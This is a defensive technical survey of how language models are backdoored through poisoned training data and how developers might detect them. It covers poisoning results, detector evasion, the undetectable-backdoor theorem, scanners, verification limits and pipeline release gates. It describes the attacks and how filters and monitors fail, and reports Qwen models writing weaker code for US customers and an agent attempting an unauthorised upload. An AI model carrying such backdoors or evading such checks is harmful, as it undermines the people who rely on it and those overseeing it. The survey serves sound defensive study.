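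The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed in at random positions. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount of text. They repeated each combination three times, for a total of 72 models. The poisoned documents were designed to implant a backdoor that made the model write gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. The researchers measured the attack's success by how much less predictable the model's text became after the trigger.

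| Model size (parameters) | Training text (tokens) | Share of text in 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, although the share of poisoned text fell more than twentyfold from the smallest model to the largest. It did not work with 100 documents.

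The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is closer to what the invented developer does. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

The team chose gibberish, a simple behaviour, partly because they could measure it straight after pretraining, the long first phase of training on raw text. They did not test whether such a backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a side experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German.

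A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) supplied part of the missing evidence in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned only the pretraining text and kept clean the later training stages that turned the models into agents, which run commands on a user's computer. The backdoor made the agent run a command chosen by the attacker. With 0.1% of the pretraining text poisoned, the largest model (4 billion parameters) ran that command on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, and on 10.5% when it was a rare string planted in the agent's input. A prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command. Standard tests did not reveal the backdoor, because the poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones.

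This confirms that a backdoor can survive clean training, but it also limits what anyone should conclude from the number 250. When Hu and colleagues cut the number of poisoned documents from about 500,000 to 2,500, the rare string worked on only 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20% in a similar run with the full number. The 1.4% result comes from a single run, and they did not test the more effective trigger with 2,500 documents. They also kept the total amount of text fixed, so the number and percentage of poisoned documents fell together, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

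Another result contradicts the constant-number finding, at least for one kind of attack. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) poisoned fine-tuning data so that a model would develop a hidden fondness for a person, country or religion. The percentage of poisoned examples mattered, and 2,000 out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. A plausible explanation is that clean text can dilute a general attitude but hardly ever contains a rare trigger, so it does nothing to weaken the trigger's link to the bad behaviour. If so, the number of poisoned documents is the right measure for backdoors. A developer still can't assume that fewer than 250 are safe, because that figure is only the number that sufficed for one easy backdoor.

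### Percentages and inspection

These results undermine any assurance about backdoors that relies on the percentage of bad data. Suppose the invented developer promises its customers that at least 99.99% of its documents are free of poison. With ten million documents, this allows 1,000 hostile ones, four times as many as Souly and colleagues needed. Adding ten million clean documents would halve the percentage of poison without removing any. A useful claim would limit the number of hostile documents, such as "fewer than 50".

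Reading a sample cannot support a claim like that. Suppose 250 of the ten million documents are hostile, and reviewers read 10,000 chosen at random. Each document they pick has a 1 in 40,000 chance of being hostile, so the chance that they meet at least one is:

> 1 − (1 − 1/40,000)^10,000 ≈ 22%

The same reasoning applied to replayed training segments. The reviewers would have to read about 119,000 documents to have a 95% chance of encountering a hostile one. At a minute each, that is nearly 2,000 hours, or roughly a working year for one person.

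If the developer is confident that an attacker could only have reached the scraped third of its data, the reviewers can draw all 10,000 documents from that third, and their chance of finding a hostile one rises to about 53%. These figures assume that reviewers recognise every hostile document they read. If they recognise only half, the 22% falls to about 12%. Some of the poison that Hu and colleagues used was written as ordinary technical text, such as a note describing a routine software fix, which a tired reviewer could easily miss.

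### Screening every document

Software can read all ten million documents, so screening is limited by how well the software recognises poison. Hu and colleagues argue that filters need to catch nearly all of it. If a filter catches 90% of hostile documents, an attacker who plants 2,500 still gets 250 through. False alarms are also a problem at this scale. A filter that wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents would flag about 100,000 of the hypothetical developer's documents, and somebody would have to read them or throw them away.

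Filters work against conspicuous attacks. In tests by Draganov and colleagues, a check for unusual word frequencies and a language-model judge each caught every poisoned example in a dataset whose trigger was a strange made-up word. Against the researchers' own attack, neither caught more than 6%, no better than the rate at which they flagged clean data. Even when told exactly how the attack worked and what it was meant to promote, the judge caught less than 6%. Having another model rewrite every answer in the dataset weakened the attack but didn't stop it. GPT-4.1 named Catholicism in 64% of answers to questions about its favourites after fine-tuning on the unscreened data with a random tenth removed, and in 44% after fine-tuning on the rewritten data.

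These results may not apply directly to a web crawl, because in most of the experiments the attacker had written every answer in the fine-tuning set, and someone who can only post web pages has far less control. The threat is more realistic for a developer who buys a finished dataset or has another model generate one. The researchers also did not formally test whether human reviewers would notice anything.

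*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested a more dilute mixture, with 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 harmless ones. It compared several configurations of three detectors of unusual text and a language-model judge, and most found no poison. The best one still missed most of the poisoned examples and reached an F1 score of 0.378. F1 combines the share of poison found with the share of alarms that were correct, and a perfect filter scores 1.

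A developer can test its filter by planting known hostile examples and counting how many the filter catches. But the result applies only to poison that resembles the planted examples. The filters that caught every made-up word in Draganov and colleagues' tests would have scored perfectly on such a test.

In the draft SL5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues call robust detection of hostile content an open research problem and write that the best available measures "are insufficient against sophisticated adversaries". In the meantime, the draft requires developers to hold all external data in a separate staging area until automated screening has cleared it. Anything the software flags goes into quarantine, where people review either all of it or a sample. Developers must also invest in research on better detection. These precautions are sensible, and the staging area at least ensures that nobody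 skips the screening. However, the detailed rules direct human reviewers to documents that the software has flagged or could not process, so people may never see a hostile document that passes the screening.

### Guarantees from voting

Since nobody can reliably find every hostile document, researchers have also tried to limit the damage that a given number of them can do. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) does this for classifiers, models that choose one answer from a fixed list. The developer splits the training data into partitions, trains one model on each, and has the models vote on every input. A digest-like function of each example's content determines its partition, so an attacker who adds one example cannot change where the others go.

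The guarantee follows from counting votes. An added or deleted example changes only one partition, so it can affect only one model and one vote. At worst, that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. The number of additions and deletions that a prediction is certain to survive is therefore:

> (winner's votes − runner-up's votes − t) / 2, rounded down

Here t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. Suppose there are 100 partitions, with 70 voting for the winner, 20 for the runner-up and 10 for other answers. After an attacker adds 24 examples, the vote could be 46 to 44, and the original answer still wins. After 25 it could be 45 to 45, so the prediction is certain to survive 25 additions if the original answer wins ties, but only 24 if it loses them. Altering an existing example can move two votes, because it amounts to deleting the old version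 and adding a new one, possibly in a different partition. The same prediction is therefore certain to survive only 12 alterations, whichever way ties go.

The developer can use the formula without knowing whether its data is clean. If models trained on a possibly poisoned dataset vote 70 to 20, the winning answer would have been the same without the poison, provided the attacker added no more than 24 examples. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the protection extends to backdoors, where the attacker also puts a trigger in the input. The formula guarantees only that poisoning did not change the answer, which may still be wrong.

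The method also reduces accuracy, because each model is trained on only a small part of the data. Levine and Feizi tested it on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs.

| Dataset | Partitions | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Additions or deletions that half the test images survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77% | 96% | 448 |
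| MNIST | 3,000 | 50% | 93% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35% | 56% | 5 |

More partitions raise the highest possible guarantee, which is half their number. On CIFAR-10, however, more partitions made the models so inaccurate that they agreed less often, and the actual guarantee shrank. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets stronger guarantees by assigning each example to several models in a planned way. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, both methods are already within a constant factor of the best possible defence when they use the most data-efficient learning method.

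The guarantee does not apply to the invented developer's language model. Classifiers vote among a few fixed answers, but 100 language models asked to write a paragraph will probably write 100 different ones. They could vote on one token at a time, but the guarantee would then have to hold at every token, and the vote would be close in the many places where several words are equally good. The proof also requires that training on the same data always gives the same model, which is hard to achieve for large models.

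The computing and storage requirements would also be prohibitive. To withstand 250 hostile additions, the developer would need at least 500 partitions and almost complete agreement among the models. It would have to fine-tune 500 models of 140 gigabytes each, with only 20,000 documents per model, and run all of them for every query. Even then, the guarantee would cover only the fine-tuning data. All 500 models would start from the same public weights, so a backdoor already in those weights could appear in all of them and decide the vote.

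## Specifying and verifying learned behaviour

A developer who cannot rule out hostile training data might try to check the finished model instead. Engineers do sometimes prove that ordinary software meets a specification, as the seL4 researchers did, and the invented developer's customers would like a similar proof that their model hides nothing. A short argument suggests that they cannot have one:

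1. Nobody can verify a property without first stating it exactly.
2. Nobody can state exactly everything that a general-purpose model should and should not do.
3. Verification therefore covers only the properties that somebody has managed to write down.
4. An attacker can hide harmful behaviour among the rest.

Verification requires an exact statement almost by definition, but the statement doesn't have to describe behaviour. A customer can verify that its model file is identical to the developer's even if neither company knows what the model will do. This check leaves open how the developer's copy will behave.

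The claim that no complete specification exists is more open to challenge. It seems right for a general model as a whole, but not for every task the model performs, because a specification can be much simpler than the thing it specifies. Anyone can define a sorted list without knowing how to write a fast sorting program. Similarly, if a language model writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, a small program can check every step. But a general model also answers requests that nobody has listed, and no program can decide whether a paragraph of advice is misleading. Even a pedestrian detector has no exact definition of a pedestrian in terms of pixels, which is why its engineers use labelled photographs.

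It follows less clearly that the attacker will succeed, because a written property can limit behaviour that nobody foresaw. For example, if the operating system blocks every outgoing connection from the server, no hidden trigger can make the model send passwords to a stranger over the network.

### Properties that can be stated exactly

This is the best reply to the argument, and it covers much of what customers worry about. Several of the release claims Tan and colleagues propose are exact enough for a program to check, including the file's digest, its format, the absence of custom code, and the limits on what the model can reach. Each still depends on other software. A format that holds only numbers gives little protection if the program that reads it has a memory flaw, which is why ONNX's security case concentrates on that program. Scanning for malicious files is also weaker evidence than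 banning the formats that can contain them. Help Net Security quotes F5 Labs researchers who warn against treating a repository's scans as a guarantee.

Permissions depend on the deployment, so the same weights can be well contained at one customer and dangerous at another. Suppose one of the invented developer's customers uses the model to summarise documents on an isolated server, while another lets it edit code and gives it passwords and a network connection. A backdoor that discloses passwords threatens only the second customer. Neither set of permissions would stop a model from writing subtly insecure code or a false summary, because the harm is in the text that the customer asked for. The specification argument therefore still applies to that kind of harm. Tan and colleagues accept this, saying that static analysis alone cannot fully detect subtle backdoors.

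### Equal scores, different models

Developers usually fill the gap in the specification with examples. They train a model on one set of examples and test it on another set of the same kind. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) shows that a training pipeline can return many different models that score about equally well on such a test, and calls such a pipeline underspecified. Which model the developer gets may depend on something as arbitrary as the random seed, the number that determines the model's starting values and other chance choices.

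"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" describes 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. On the standard test, they averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points, so they looked interchangeable. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, average accuracy was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A model's standard score barely predicted its score on the pixelated pictures. The paper also reports similar variation among ten models for diagnosing eye disease when tested on images from a type of camera absent from the training data.

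None of these models had been attacked, and the researchers tested only the altered pictures they thought to try. The security risk is that an insider could train 50 versions with different seeds, look for a useful weakness in each, and release the most exploitable one. The test scores would look normal and every entry in the training record would be true. Choi and colleagues' method of deriving the seed from the documents' digests would make this harder, because the insider could no longer choose the seed freely.

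### What a formal proof covers

Formal verification of a neural network proves that a stated property holds for every input in a stated range, including inputs that nobody has tried. A common technique is bound propagation, which calculates the lowest and highest values that each part of the network can take. Suppose a tiny network with two inputs, x and y, approves a request if its output is above zero:

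> a = max(0, x + y); b = max(0, x − y); output = a − 2b

For a request with x = 0.5 and y = 0.4, the output is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, so the network approves the request. If someone changes each input by up to 0.1, x + y is still at least 0.7 and x − y is at most 0.3. The output is therefore at least 0.7 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.1. This is above zero, so no such change can reverse the decision.

If each input can change by 0.15, the same method cannot prove the decision safe, even though it is. With a at least 0.6 and b at most 0.4, the lower bound is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. This bound is too low because it combines the smallest a, which requires x = 0.35, with the largest b, which requires x = 0.65.

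Splitting the problem into two cases fixes this. If x is at least y, the output simplifies to 3y − x, which is at least 0.75 − 0.65 = 0.1. If x is less than y, b is zero and the output is at least 0.6. The output is positive in both cases, so the proof succeeds.

Each unit like b, which may or may not be zero, can double the number of cases, so fifty such units could require about a quadrillion. Verification tools use tighter bounds to avoid most of this splitting into cases, but researchers have mostly applied them to image classifiers and controllers with at most a few million parameters. The invented developer's model is more than ten thousand times larger.

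The main difficulty is choosing what to prove, and a faster method would not remove it. The proof above shows that small changes cannot reverse one decision. It doesn't show that the decision was right, and it doesn't cover requests outside the range. A trigger in a language model is typically a word or phrase, not a small change to a number. A proof that excludes such a trigger would have to cover every text that might contain it, and somebody would have to define the harmful response exactly.

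### Undetectable backdoors

There is also a theoretical limit on what any inspection can find. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays a dishonest company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it make a tiny change to any application, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the classifier approves it. The researchers proved two main results, under different assumptions, showing that the bank may have no practical way to discover this.

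| | Black-box result | White-box result |
|---|---|---|
| What the bank can do | Send the model inputs and see its answers | Also read the weights and the training data |
| Models covered | Any classifier | Two simple kinds built on random features |
| Assumption | Secure digital signatures exist | Certain problems, about lattices or about hidden patterns in random data, are too hard to solve |
| Conclusion | No efficient method finds even one input where the original and backdoored models differ | No efficient method tells a backdoored model from an honest one |

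In the black-box construction, the model checks whether fine details of the input form a valid digital signature. If they do, it returns the attacker's chosen answer instead of the normal one. Testers without the key cannot forge a signature, so they will not find a triggering input, however many inputs they try. The black-box guarantee does not cover inspection of the weights, which might reveal the signature check.

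In the white-box construction, the dishonest company runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers, so there is no such visible part. The tampered numbers look random to anyone without the key, even if the company reveals them. An auditor who replayed the run with the recorded numbers would reproduce the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that a check on training would also have to cover the randomness, for example by having the verifier supply it.

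The theorem also limits formal verification. Suppose a training method always produced robust classifiers, meaning that no small change to an input could alter their answers. An attacker could use an undetectable backdoor to produce a classifier that looks the same but whose answer to every input can be altered by a small change. A correct verifier cannot certify the backdoored classifier. If it is also efficient, it must fail to certify nearly all the honestly trained ones too, because otherwise its results could be used to tell them apart from the backdoored one.

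The theorem does not show that any existing model has a backdoor of this kind. The white-box result covers only models much simpler than a language model, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether it extends to other popular training methods. Their attacker also controls the training, unlike someone who only posts web pages.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that this last difference matters. The paper considers attackers who can influence training only through the labels of poisoned examples, meaning the responses those examples teach. Such a backdoor works only if the training process learns from the examples which inputs count as triggers. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same process and learn the same rule, so an attacker cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

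Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters matched the theory. When the trigger rule depended on one secret position in the input, the attacker and the defender both succeeded as the number of examples grew, but both did no better than chance when the rule depended on a cryptographically hard secret.

The proof assumes that the defender has a representative set of triggering inputs, which defenders usually lack. Kaneko states that the result is about reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting or removing a backdoor. The invented developer can take some reassurance from it about the scraped documents, if the poisoning there fits the paper's conditions, but none about the public starting weights, because whoever made those controlled the random numbers and could edit the weights directly.

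### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Since Goldwasser and colleagues published their theorem, theorists have replied that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. For example, suppose the right answer for any number x is known to be a fixed multiple of x, and a model gives 3x except at a secret trigger value, 7, where it gives 0. A user who needs the answer for 7 picks a large random number, say 4,000, asks the model about 4,007 and 4,000, and subtracts the second answer from the first. The model returns 12,021 and 12,000, so the user gets the correct answer, 21, without learning that 7 was a trigger. The method fails only if one of the two random-looking numbers is a trigger, which is very unlikely if triggers are rare.

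This works because the user knows that the right answers are exactly proportional to the input. No comparable rule connects the right answer to one English question with the right answers to two others. This kind of removal therefore requires part of the specification that a general model lacks.

Other remedies need less knowledge but give weaker guarantees. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest adding random noise to each input, which disrupts the attacker's small change if the user knows roughly how large it can be. They also proved that their signature-based backdoor can survive a little further training of the model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites experiments in which a specialised form of adversarial training improved the removal of backdoors from language models without knowledge of the trigger. Researchers can easily measure success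 in such experiments because they planted the trigger themselves, but a customer treating a suspect model has no known trigger to test and so cannot tell directly whether the treatment worked.

### TrojAI

The theorem concerns the cleverest possible attacker, but ordinary backdoors may be much easier to find. The largest test of this was TrojAI, which the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, ran from 2020. Evaluators trained many clean and backdoored models, then ran competing teams' detectors on models the teams had never seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) reports the final results.

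Most successful detectors used either weight analysis or trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the parameters. It is fast and works best when the detector has known clean and poisoned models to learn from, but its accuracy falls as models grow. Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off suspicious behaviour. It takes much more computing but was arguably more successful, especially on the larger models of the later rounds.

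Perfect detection of reliable backdoors is poor evidence that a detector will find less reliable ones. In a 2024 round on language models, the best detectors from four teams separated clean models from backdoored ones perfectly, but every trigger in that round worked more than 95% of the time. When the evaluators tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, performance in the worst case fell to roughly random guessing. A similar test in an earlier round, on question-answering models, found only a small drop. An unreliable trigger may still be good enough for an attacker who can try it many times.

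The teams also found what they call natural trojans, which are false shortcuts that clean models can learn, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker can exploit these much like planted triggers. They caused false alarms throughout the programme. They also make it less clear what a detector should flag, because an exploitable shortcut may harm a customer whether or not anyone intended it.

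Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet guarantee complete removal of a backdoor. They also say that TrojAI did not fully cover models above 7 billion parameters, and the invented developer's model is ten times that size.

### Scanners for language models

Newer scanners try to detect backdoors without knowing the trigger or what it does. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes one that relies on models' tendency to memorise the examples that implanted the backdoor. The scanner prompts the model with the markers that structure its chats, which can make it reproduce fragments of those examples. It then tests each suspicious fragment for signs of a trigger, such as a sudden loss of variety in the model's output. The scanner often needs to recover only an approximate trigger, because part of the original phrase may still activate the backdoor. *Defense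 Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise found that words other than the planted trigger could produce the harmful response.

According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, Microsoft's scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also reconstructed a working trigger in most of six models that had learned to write insecure code. These are good results, but 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still have about a one-in-four chance of passing all 13. Even at a 1% false-alarm rate, if one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, the scanner would raise about 11 false alarms for every backdoor it found.

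Microsoft tested the scanner on models with up to 14 billion parameters and recommends it as one defence among several. The scanner needs the model's weights, works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and may miss other kinds of backdoor. Its reliance on memorised examples may be another limitation, since Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak evidence of such memorisation in their own backdoored model.

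Their alternative is to train a second model, which they assume is clean, to copy the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts. The copy learns the normal behaviour but not the hidden one, so the two models should differ most on prompts close to the trigger. In one test, the backdoor responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. The difference on triggering prompts was 204 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts, compared with about 4 for prompts that almost matched the trigger. The two figures were much closer, at 7 and 4, for a backdoor that required both a claim to work for the federal government and a question about policy.

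The method ranks suspicious prompts for a person to read, so Haselhorst and colleagues give no detection or false-alarm rates. It works only if some of the prompts resemble the trigger. The researchers added a few groups of such prompts to their test set, arguing that any large collection would contain them. This assumption is plausible when the trigger is Harry Potter, but less so when it is an arbitrary string of characters.

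Some other results concern easier tasks. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied planted triggers that switched a model from English to French or German, and found internal signals that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. However, the researchers already knew the triggers, and the signals that revealed a trigger did not necessarily control the response. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) tested its detector on only 40 responses from a single model, half of them triggered. An assurance case that cites a scanner should therefore state the scanner's score and the models and backdoors it was tested on.

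### The Qwen cases

Several incidents and experiments in 2026 involved Alibaba's Qwen models. ProjectDiscovery planted one of the two backdoors described earlier, and Pillar Security and Fujitsu planted the other, so the researchers knew what they had hidden. ProjectDiscovery warned companies that "almost nothing you run today would notice" a model backdoored this way. Both cases show that outsiders can alter an open model, but they are not evidence that Alibaba's own release contains a backdoor.

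Odd behaviour is harder to interpret when nobody admits to planting it. Arghire (2026), in *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code When Told It's for US*, reports that code from Qwen3-Coder was 19% more likely to be hackable when the request came from a US defence contractor. A reviewer could read any one of those programs and find only an ordinary mistake. The pattern appears only if somebody thinks to compare many answers to requests that are identical except for the customer. Even then, the comparison cannot show whether a person planted the difference or the model learned it from its training text.

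A Qwen agent tried to upload data to a server in Beijing, which led many people to suspect a backdoor. Check Point, a security company, replayed that moment 64 times to investigate (*Backdoor or Confused Agent?*, 2026). Repetition can show how often a model does something and which details of the situation matter, but it cannot by itself establish intent. A rule that blocked uploads to unlisted servers would have been useful to the customer whether the agent was backdoored or confused.

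### Verified, tested or neither

Claims about a finished model fall into three groups, according to the strongest support that a developer can now give them.

| Claim | Strongest support | Method or obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| This file is the one the developer signed | Verification | Compare digests and check the signature |
| Loading this file runs no code from it | Verification, if the loading software is sound | Check the format and ban embedded code |
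| The model cannot reach unlisted servers from this machine | Verification, if the operating system enforces the rule | Inspect and enforce permissions |
| No small change to this input reverses the decision | Verification for small networks, testing for large ones | Propagate bounds, or try many changes |
| The model refuses requests like those on this list | Testing | Ask it, and measure how often it refuses |
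| The model has no backdoor of a kind that this scanner usually finds | Testing | Run the scanner, and report its known error rates |
| The model has no backdoor of any kind | Neither | The trigger may be one that no test includes |
| The model always behaves as intended | Neither | Nobody can write down all that was intended |

A test can still refute either of the last two claims by finding a single counterexample. The customers' question about hidden behaviour is of the same kind, so the invented developer should not answer it with a plain "no". It could say that a named scanner found no trigger in the file with a given digest, report how well the scanner has performed on models of similar size, and list the permissions the model needs. A customer could check each part of that answer and could see that a backdoor might remain.

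## Gates between stages of the lifecycle

A gate is a decision point where an artifact or training run may proceed only if the required evidence exists and is still valid. For example, a scanner's report on a finished model affects the release only if the developer cannot release the model without it. People sometimes use the word for weaker arrangements. A checklist records what somebody should do, but an engineer can leave a box empty and release the model anyway. A review meeting produces a decision, which works as a gate only if the release tool blocks any release that lacks it. A monitor raises an alarm about activity already under way, but someone still has to stop the activity.

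A gate also needs a rule for when evidence is missing or the checking software has crashed. A fail-closed gate lets nothing through in those cases. If it opened instead, an attacker could get past it by crashing the software.

### Five gates for the invented developer

The table shows where the invented developer could place gates and what each would require.

| Gate | What has to wait | Evidence required |
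|---|---|---|
| Data intake | A batch of documents | Source and date of each document, digests taken on arrival, screening results |
| Start of training | A training run | Digests of the approved data, code, settings and starting weights |
| Promotion of a checkpoint | A checkpoint that someone wants to resume from, test or release | A digest recorded when the software saved it, and a replay of the last segment if it is the final one |
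| Release | The final weights | Signature, format check, backdoor scan and test results, all for exactly this file |
| Update | A replacement for a released model | Everything required at release, plus a comparison with the old model and a tested way to return to it |

The gate at the start of training takes little effort, since it only compares a few digests, and it can prevent a long run on the wrong data. The checkpoint gate guards against an insider who alters a checkpoint and forces a restart.

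NIST's Special Publication 800-218A (2024) extends the agency's secure software development framework to generative AI. It recommends that developers confirm the integrity of training and fine-tuning data before use, which includes looking for signs of poisoning and tracking where the data came from, when known. An intake gate enforces this kind of check, but each developer has to decide where to enforce the recommended practices and what result is good enough.

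Strict enforcement is difficult because much of the evidence doesn't exist. The invented developer starts from a public model with no training record, so a gate that required one would block the whole project. Tan and colleagues therefore propose a gate with three outcomes: allow, quarantine or block. The gate checks the file format, verifies any signatures and provenance statements supplied with the artifact, and scans the packages and any parts of the file that could run code. For high-risk artifacts, it can also use reports from security software that monitors programs as they run. It records every decision in a form that auditors can search.

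In one worked example, a team downloads a checkpoint and tokenizer from a public site. The files are unsigned and in a format that can run code when loaded. The gate quarantines them and records what is missing and what would fix it, such as repackaging the model in a safe format. If the organisation has an isolated test machine, it can load the model there. An unexpected network connection during the test would change the decision from quarantine to block.

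Quarantine keeps the artifact out of the pipeline while a person reviews it, but that person may have no better evidence than the gate used. The hypothetical developer could repackage its starting model, but any backdoor would remain and the training record would still be missing. The developer will probably accept the model eventually, and should then list the missing record as an open defeater in its assurance case. If every public model is quarantined and then accepted in this way, quarantine only delays acceptance. Tan and colleagues plan to measure how often people grant exceptions and how often the gate stops harmless artifacts, which would show whether this is happening.

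### When old evidence still counts

Gates take a lot of time and compute when a pipeline changes every day. Repeating a backdoor scan of 140 gigabytes after someone corrects a spelling mistake in the documentation yields nothing new, so teams reuse earlier results. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (Mukhopadhyay and Nalla, 2026) describes when this is safe.

In their scheme, each check produces a signed evidence record. It contains the result, the digests of the files that the check read, the intended deployment, the date and the signer. A policy lists which checks are mandatory at each level of risk and declares the inputs of every check. The gate accepts a record for a new release only if six conditions hold:

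1. The signature is valid and comes from a key that the policy authorises for this check.
2. The rules for the check, meaning its declared inputs, maximum age and authorised signers, are still the ones in the policy.
3. The record names the same deployment context as the release, including its intended use and level of risk.
4. The record lists exactly the declared inputs, and their digests match the files in the release.
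5. The record is no older than the policy permits.
6. The result was a pass.

Suppose the hypothetical developer has a month-old scan report. If it has retrained the model since the scan, the weights have a new digest and the report fails the fourth condition. If the weights are the same but a customer now wants to give the model passwords and a network connection, the report fails the third condition.

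Every mandatory check needs a valid record, and the release must reference the policy in force. A team cannot avoid checks by calling its system low-risk, because the risk classification is also a mandatory check with a record tied to the deployment.

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla separate the gate from the planner, the program that decides which checks to repeat after a change. The gate works out the mandatory checks from the policy and examines the records itself, without ever reading the planner's output. A faulty planner can therefore waste computing time or delay a release, but it cannot get a release through without a valid record for every mandatory check.

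This design was tested against nine manipulations and compared with two simpler gates. A planner-trusting gate releases a model when every check the planner scheduled has passed, much as many automated build systems do. A signature-only gate requires a signed pass for each mandatory check and the current policy, but does not verify who signed the record or which deployment or file versions it describes.

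| Manipulation | Planner-trusting gate | Signature-only gate | Full gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planner skips a fairness check that a new dataset made necessary | Released | Released | Held |
| A team presents evidence from a different deployment | Released | Released | Held |
| Someone changes a failed privacy result to a pass after signing | Released | Held | Held |
| The model team signs its own robustness result | Released | Released | Held |
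| The evidence has expired | Held | Released | Held |
| The policy changes before release | Released | Held | Held |
| A team submits a high-risk system as low-risk | Released | Released | Held |
| Nobody ran a mandatory check | Released | Held | Held |
| An undeclared input to the fairness check changes | Released | Released | Released |

The full gate stopped eight of the nine manipulations, the signature-only gate three and the planner-trusting gate one. That last success was mostly due to the planner, which reran the expired check and got a failing result. The researchers chose the manipulations themselves, so the results don't show how often the full gate would stop real attackers. The researchers also assume that authorised signers report honestly and keep their keys safe, and that nobody has tampered with the policy or the gate.

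No gate stopped the last manipulation, because a gate can compare only declared inputs. For example, the invented developer's backdoor scan depends on both the weights and the tokenizer. If the policy declares only the weights, the developer can replace the tokenizer and the old scan report will still meet every condition.

### How often declarations are incomplete

To measure how common this fault is, Mukhopadhyay and Nalla studied public projects that use Data Version Control (DVC), a tool that divides a pipeline into stages and reruns a stage only when its definition or a declared input changes. They replayed the history of 714 projects, covering 38,083 commits (saved changes). They treated each stage as a stand-in for a check and its output as the evidence. They used static analysis, which examines code without running it, to trace which other files each stage imports or refers to. They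 could then see when a stage's code or configuration had changed but DVC's rule would have kept the old result.

DVC's rule avoided 83.4% of stage runs. It reused at least one stale result in 3.3% of commits, and this happened at least once in 31% of the projects. The table compares it with stricter rules.

| Rule | Stage runs avoided | Commits with stale reuse | Same, counting environment changes |
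|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun everything | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Use declared inputs (DVC) | 83.4% | 3.3% | 13.2% |
| Add imported code | 81.6% | 0.4% | 10.5% |
| Add imported code and environment | 73.8% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Rerun everything after an undeclared change | 45.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

A program can automatically add imported code to the declarations, which removes most stale reuse with very little overhead. The 0.4% figure does not count reuse after changes to the environment, such as new versions of software packages. Static analysis cannot determine whether a new package version affects a particular stage, so many of those reuses may be harmless. A security gate should probably count them anyway, because a compromised package reaches the pipeline as an environment change. A gate that counts them still avoids nearly three quarters of the runs.

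Reused results from evaluation stages were most often stale, at 4.9%, compared with 2.8% for training and 2.0% for data preparation. Evaluation results are also the most likely to serve as evidence at a gate.

A stale result can still be correct. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla examined 40 random cases by hand and confirmed an undeclared dependency in 36, but judged that the change had plausibly altered the result in only 14. In one of the 14, the change rewrote the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model, for agents being tested on a benchmark. Many of the harmless changes added a helper function or altered what a program logged. Combining the audit with the replay, they estimate that about 1.2% of commits reused a result that was plausibly out of date in substance.

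The same fault existed in a public pipeline that the Cook County Assessor's Office in Illinois maintains to produce initial values for homes in the county. Until August 2024, the pipeline declared the data and settings for each stage but not the scripts that the stages run. In January 2024, someone corrected a line in the evaluation script that capped every estimated value at 1 before the script calculated how uniform and fair the assessments were. An estimate of 300,000 would have counted as 1. The corrected line made 1 the minimum instead. DVC had no record that the stage depended on the script, so its usual command would have kept the old statistics, and a gate that checked declared inputs would have accepted them.

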